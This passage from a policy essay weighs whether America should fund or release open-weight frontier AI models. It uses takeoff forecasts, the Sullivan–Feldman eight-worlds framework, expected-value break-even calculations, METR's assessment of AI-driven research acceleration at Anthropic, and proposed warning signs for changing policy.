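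Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect much less time. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. If they are right, the program would have about a year before the models it had promoted began to look primitive.

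A fast takeoff in the laboratory might not bring equally fast change elsewhere. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that the speed at which people and organizations change will limit how fast AI transforms society. A ministry that has just approved an American model for its tax office may still be using it three years later, whatever the labs have built since. This gives American models more time to win adoption than the pace of progress in the labs suggests. But the ministry's model would be obsolete by then, and its dependence on that model would give America little power if stronger AI determined every important outcome.

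### Sullivan and Feldman's eight futures

Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the government, offer a way to plan without choosing one forecast. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in Foreign Affairs in January, they ask three questions:

- Will AI progress accelerate toward superintelligence, AI that far outpaces humans, or reach a long plateau?
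- Will other countries find it easy or hard to copy a breakthrough?
- Is China racing for the frontier, or does it plan to imitate and sell cheaply what others invent?

Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds.

| World | AI progress | Copying | China | Advice that bears on open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Protect weights and data centers from theft and tighten export controls |
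| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Give allies and partners secure access and prevent uncontrolled spread |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Prepare defenses and cooperate to keep the technology from irresponsible groups |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to build defenses, and spread safe systems abroad |
| 5 | Plateau | Hard | Racing | Get capable systems into wide use early, including ones behind the frontier |
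| 6 | Plateau | Hard | Not racing | Offer partners access but keep critical elements at home |
| 7 | Plateau | Easy | Racing | Publish or widely license "safe versions" of key systems |
| 8 | Plateau | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the default; open models will probably dominate |

Sullivan and Feldman support publishing most strongly in World Seven, because secrecy achieves little there. They favor selective access in World Two, where America is alone at the frontier and can choose its partners. Those worlds differ in all three answers, so it helps to change one answer at a time.

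If China stops racing, World Seven becomes World Eight, where open models do even better. If copying becomes hard instead, it becomes World Five, where America still wants its models widely used but has more reason to protect the best ones. If progress leads to superintelligence, it becomes World Three, where Sullivan and Feldman would try to keep the technology from spreading to rogue states and other dangerous users. So their case for publishing requires both a plateau in AI progress and easy copying, and depends less on China's intentions.

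They don't define a "safe version." They want such models to run on American or allied platforms, but anyone can run published weights on a Chinese platform. Licensing would serve that aim better than publishing, at least with customers who respect the license.

Their first question is also separate from takeoff speed. AI might reach superintelligence gradually over 25 years. That would put America in one of the first four worlds but still leave it time to benefit from adoption. America could encourage wide use for a decade or more, then become stricter as the danger approached.

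### Why ease of copying matters too

Publishing a closed model's weights saves rivals the time they would have needed to copy it, whether that is a month or three years. In a fast takeoff, those three years could be decisive.

Copying the models that labs sell looks fairly easy now, since open models trail them by about three to seven months on most measures. Copying could become harder. In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal warns that AI able to improve itself quickly could widen the gap between leading countries and the rest. If model development also kept needing enormous computing power, energy and money, countries such as India and Japan might never catch up. They would badly want a published frontier model, and so would China if its own labs were falling behind.

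On the other hand, Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher built in the near future, and maybe its weights. If that is right, keeping such a model closed would delay China less than the model's owners hoped, unless they first improved their security.

American policy also affects how easy copying is. Sullivan and Feldman list espionage, distillation and leaked weights as easy ways to catch up. In World One, America keeps its lead because copying is hard. If it published a frontier model there, it would make copying easier and push itself toward World Three.

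### Four policies in four situations

The table compares the main options under slow and fast takeoff. Conditional release here means releasing a model only if it passes tests for dangerous abilities.

| Policy | Slow takeoff, easy copying | Slow takeoff, hard copying | Fast takeoff, easy copying | Fast takeoff, hard copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No support | China keeps most developers | Closed American services win many users, but Chinese models serve those who work offline | Rivals advance anyway, and defenders have fewer American models to run themselves | America keeps its lead |
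| Support up to the level of the best open model | America wins some users and gives rivals little | America wins fewer users, because the best open model trails further | Little added danger at first, but the best open model soon becomes dangerous itself | Little danger and little lasting influence |
| Release at the frontier | America wins the most users and gives up a short lead | America wins the most users and gives up a long lead | Defenders lose months they need to prepare | Rivals get a lead they could not have closed |
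| Conditional release | Nearly as many users, if the limits cover only dangerous abilities | Many users, at the cost of a lead in harmless uses | Some protection, until a rival publishes an equivalent model | The strongest models stay closed, if the tests keep up |

Frontier release has the widest range of outcomes. It does best in a slow takeoff where copying is easy, but many of the users it would win there would also accept a model that is only as good as the Chinese ones. In a fast takeoff where copying is hard, it does worse than any other policy.

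Supporting American models only up to the level of the best open model never adds much to the capabilities that are already openly available. The policy works worst in a fast takeoff with easy copying, when a Chinese lab might publish a model that nobody should publish. A second model of the same strength would add less danger than the first, but it could still add some by being cheaper to run or easier to alter. The government should therefore also set an absolute limit on capability and stop paying once matching the best open model would mean exceeding that limit.

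Conditional release depends on tests that keep up with the models. At five times today's pace, models would improve as much during a two-month evaluation as they now do in ten months, and the test tasks may be too easy by the time the evaluators finish. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI needs for AI research are already getting harder to measure. A safety margin that lasts a year at today's pace would last about ten weeks at five times that pace.

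Offering no support is the easiest policy to reverse. But if takeoff is slow, America may have to start again from behind, with fewer engineers who know how to build open models and more developers who are used to Qwen.

### When a frontier release pays

Let A be what America gains from publishing a frontier model if the takeoff is slow, compared with keeping the model closed. Let C be what it loses by publishing if the takeoff is fast, and p the probability of a fast takeoff. The expected value of publishing is:

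(1 − p) × A − p × C

This is positive only if:

p < A / (A + C)

If publishing brings a gain of 10 units in a slow takeoff and a loss of 40 in a fast one, its expected value is positive only when the chance of a fast takeoff is below 10/50, or 20%.

| Gain if slow (A) | Loss if fast (C) | Publishing pays if the chance of a fast takeoff is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 | 40 | 20% |
| 5 | 40 | 11% |
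| 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 10 | 990 | 1% |

Halving the gain (A) lowers the break-even point from 20% to 11%. There is good reason to doubt the gain, because Llama's users left within about two years. Misuse in a slow takeoff would reduce the gain further, because A must be net of that harm.

The loss includes only the extra harm from publication, so it depends heavily on how easy copying is. If easy copying reduced the loss from 40 to 5, publishing would be worthwhile up to a probability of 67%. If easy and hard copying were equally likely, the average loss would be 22.5 and the break-even probability would be 31%.

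People who fear that a fast takeoff could end in human extinction may want to set C extremely high, but they would first have to estimate how much publication adds to that danger. Publication could add a great deal if it drew more developers into the race or made a slowdown impossible, but publishing an earlier model might change little if closed labs were going to lose control of their own AI anyway.

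Matching existing open models is a much easier choice under the same formula. Suppose that policy gains 6 in a slow takeoff and loses 1 in a fast one. Its expected value is then positive unless the chance of a fast takeoff exceeds 86%.

### What waiting is worth

The break-even formula assumes that America must publish now or never. It can also wait a year, watch how AI develops, and publish then if the takeoff looks slow. Suppose the wait costs 3 of the 10 units of gain, because some users settle on other models. With a 10% chance of a fast takeoff and a loss of 40, the choices compare as follows:

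- Publish now: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5
- Never publish: 0
- Wait a year, then publish only if the takeoff is slow: 0.9 × 7 = 6.3

Publishing now is better than never publishing, but waiting is better than either. If d is the loss from the delay, waiting is better than publishing now whenever p is above d / (d + C), which here is 3/43, or about 7%. A government that put the chance at 10% would therefore be wrong to publish now, even though the simple formula seems to recommend it.

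This example assumes that a year is long enough to learn whether takeoff will be fast. If observers would recognize a coming fast takeoff only three times in four, waiting would be worth 5.3, still slightly more than publishing now. If they also raised a false alarm in one slow takeoff out of ten and cancelled the release, waiting would be worth about 4.7, less than publishing now. The value of waiting therefore depends on how much the government can learn in the meantime. If a fast takeoff is more likely than the example assumes, even imperfect warnings would justify the delay.

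America can also keep more of the gain while it waits by supporting models at the level of the best open ones. Users of these models would already have American tools and suppliers if a stronger release followed.

RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply similar reasoning to AI strategy as a whole in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want America to avoid disaster whatever course advanced AI takes and to keep its leaders' long-term options open. Releasing a frontier model's weights removes some of those options. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic wants the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Such a pause would be harder to enforce if anyone with enough chips could continue from the published weights.

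### Evidence of a fast takeoff

In August 2026 METR sent a small team to Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Over 11 weeks the team examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

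The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding 19 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 if models from other labs are included. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

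Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information was confidential and could help other AI developers. It also sold shares to the public around that time, so it had a commercial reason to appear to be moving quickly. But METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, and METR's conclusion would still matter if the true figure were 1.5.

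If AI progress doubles in pace, a six-month lag equals a year of progress at the old pace. The labor behind that progress may have sped up by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reaches this conclusion in three steps. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was not on the Anthropic project.

- Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
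- Researchers also need computing power to test ideas. If labor and experiments matter equally, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labor, so labor has to speed up by the square of two to three, or roughly four to nine times.
- Easy ideas run out sooner when research moves faster, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labor, perhaps ten times the old amount.

Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speed-up, of about 12 times. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and people often overestimate how much a tool helps them.

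METR's assessment changed forecasts quickly. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its dates for AI that can replace a lab's software engineers by more than a year, with Daniel Kokotajlo's median going from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had changed little. The group now derives from METR's assessment that AI is speeding up progress by 1.7 times. In August, even Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of that speedup in November.

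The group's November methods mostly date the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. Its members see a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually everything before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thinks a good plan has to work whether or not the decisive events happen that year.

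AI that overtook every human expert by the end of 2027 would count as a fast takeoff. If the chance of that is 35%, the low end of the group's range, publishing at the frontier is worthwhile only if the loss is less than 1.9 times the gain. At 65%, the loss would have to be about half the gain or less. Someone who put the chance at 5% could accept a loss of up to 19 times the gain.

These forecasts cover only the period before 2028, and a takeoff that begins in 2031 could also be fast. Weights published now would be too old by then to add much to the danger, but continuing to publish frontier models until 2031 would carry the full risk.

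### The case for slow progress

The best reason to doubt these forecasts is that they extrapolate from tasks whose answers a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. If choosing what to study and recognizing a good idea remain human work, those tasks may limit the gains from faster coding.

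AI seems to be improving at some of this judgment. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's success rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% the following April, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. But choosing the next step is easier than choosing a new line of research, and Anthropic ran the test itself.

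Data from inside other companies also suggest that AI accomplishes less than the forecasts imply. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's task-length measure with what AI accomplishes in real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated tasks are 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google.

A ratio of 33 is only about five doublings. Task length has been doubling roughly every four months, so if real work improved at that rate, it would lag the extrapolation by about 20 months. That would move an event forecast for late 2027 to the middle of 2029, which is still soon for a strategy that needs at least three years. But Ramez Naam finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's figure rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, the delay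 could be much longer.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives a deeper reason to expect slow progress. When Anthropic published a chart of how much research work it delegates to Claude, he objected that delegating a task is far from automating a whole process, and further still from an intelligence explosion. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers, and he finds it unclear whether users are much better off. He expects the same in research, where people will do the work that nobody can specify as a task.

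Narayanan also worries that researchers who all use the same models will have similar ideas, so each will produce more without speeding up science as a whole. He concedes that it may be too early to see this at AI companies. METR's figures partly address this worry because they measure how much the models improve rather than how busy researchers are. However, they mostly rely on well-defined tests, which skeptics see as a weakness.

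Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* partly supports both views. Progress on several measures sped up when reasoning models appeared in 2024, but it may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. The skeptics' evidence makes a takeoff in 2027 less likely than the AI Futures Project believes. The chance is still too high to ignore, because if a frontier release would lose four times as much in a fast takeoff as it would gain in a slow one, it stops being worthwhile once the chance of a fast takeoff reaches 20%.

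### Strong AI doesn't automatically bring power

A rival that gets a powerful model still has to put it to use. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that neither America nor China would automatically dominate the world by building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans at a wide variety of tasks. A country would have to turn AGI into wealth, military strength or influence. To do so, it would need the AI to do specific valuable jobs more cheaply than the alternatives, and these efforts would sometimes fail.

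In the break-even formula, this reduces the loss from helping China, because Chinese ministries and factories would need time to learn to use an American model well. It also reduces what America gains from holding a lead, and makes it more likely that adoption will still matter after AI becomes very capable. The argument applies best to national power. It hardly applies to misuse, because a criminal with a virus design doesn't need a productive economy. It is also weaker for AI research, because a lab can put a stronger model to work there almost at once.

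CNAS recommends that the United States keep its technology from aiding China's AI development and offer other countries AI that respects democracy without unnecessarily restricting their choices. These two recommendations can conflict over open weights, but an open-weight model that matches Chinese models without surpassing them could satisfy both.

Part of the disagreement comes from using "fast takeoff" to mean different things. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) distinguishes the claims that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will rapidly transform the world. The loss from releasing a frontier model's weights depends mainly on how capable AI becomes, while the time available for adoption depends more on how quickly the world changes.

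If capabilities advance quickly but institutions change slowly, America might suffer the loss and still get some of the gain from adoption. But in the example with a gain of 10 and a loss of 40, keeping half the gain in that case raises the break-even probability of a fast takeoff only from 20% to 22%. So although slow institutional change is a good reason to expect adoption to last longer, it adds little to the case for releasing the weights of frontier models.

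### Signs that should change the policy

Sullivan and Feldman want intelligence agencies to track the pace of frontier progress, the speed of copying and shifts in Chinese investment. The government could decide in advance how to respond to each change.

| Sign | What it suggests | Change in policy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent auditors confirm that AI has at least doubled a leading lab's pace of progress | A fast takeoff may have begun | Suspend frontier releases, and pay only for models no stronger than existing open ones |
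| AI chooses productive research directions and designs useful experiments by itself | A human bottleneck is disappearing | Set stricter limits on publishing models that can do AI research |
| Labs' internal models pull further ahead of the ones they sell | Public comparisons understate the lag | Measure any release delay from internal models |
| Open models match new closed ones within weeks, on private tests too | Copying has become easy | Spend more on defense, and relax limits on abilities that are already public |
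| The lag on private tests grows beyond a year | Copying has become hard | Keep frontier weights closed even if their abilities look only moderately dangerous |
| Progress returns to its old pace for a year although labs use AI heavily | A slow takeoff is more likely | Consider stronger releases and longer adoption programs |

The first of these signs may already have appeared. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", roughly double the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much. The company said in a securities filing that it might meet this threshold imminently. Cotra read METR's assessment and thinks the company already has.

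METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A company can therefore fail to notice that its models have crossed a threshold it set, or at least disagree with outsiders about whether they have.

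The public would probably notice even later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could still believe progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The continuing acceleration was clear only from the unreleased models. So to notice a fast takeoff in time, the government would need regular access to internal test results, including the parts that companies redact.

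Stopping should also require less evidence than starting again, because lost users are easier to recover than published weights. A funding contract could set this rule from the start and guarantee that the developer still gets paid for training a model if the government asks it to hold back the weights. Without that guarantee, the developer would lose money by acting on a warning, and so would have a reason to dispute it.
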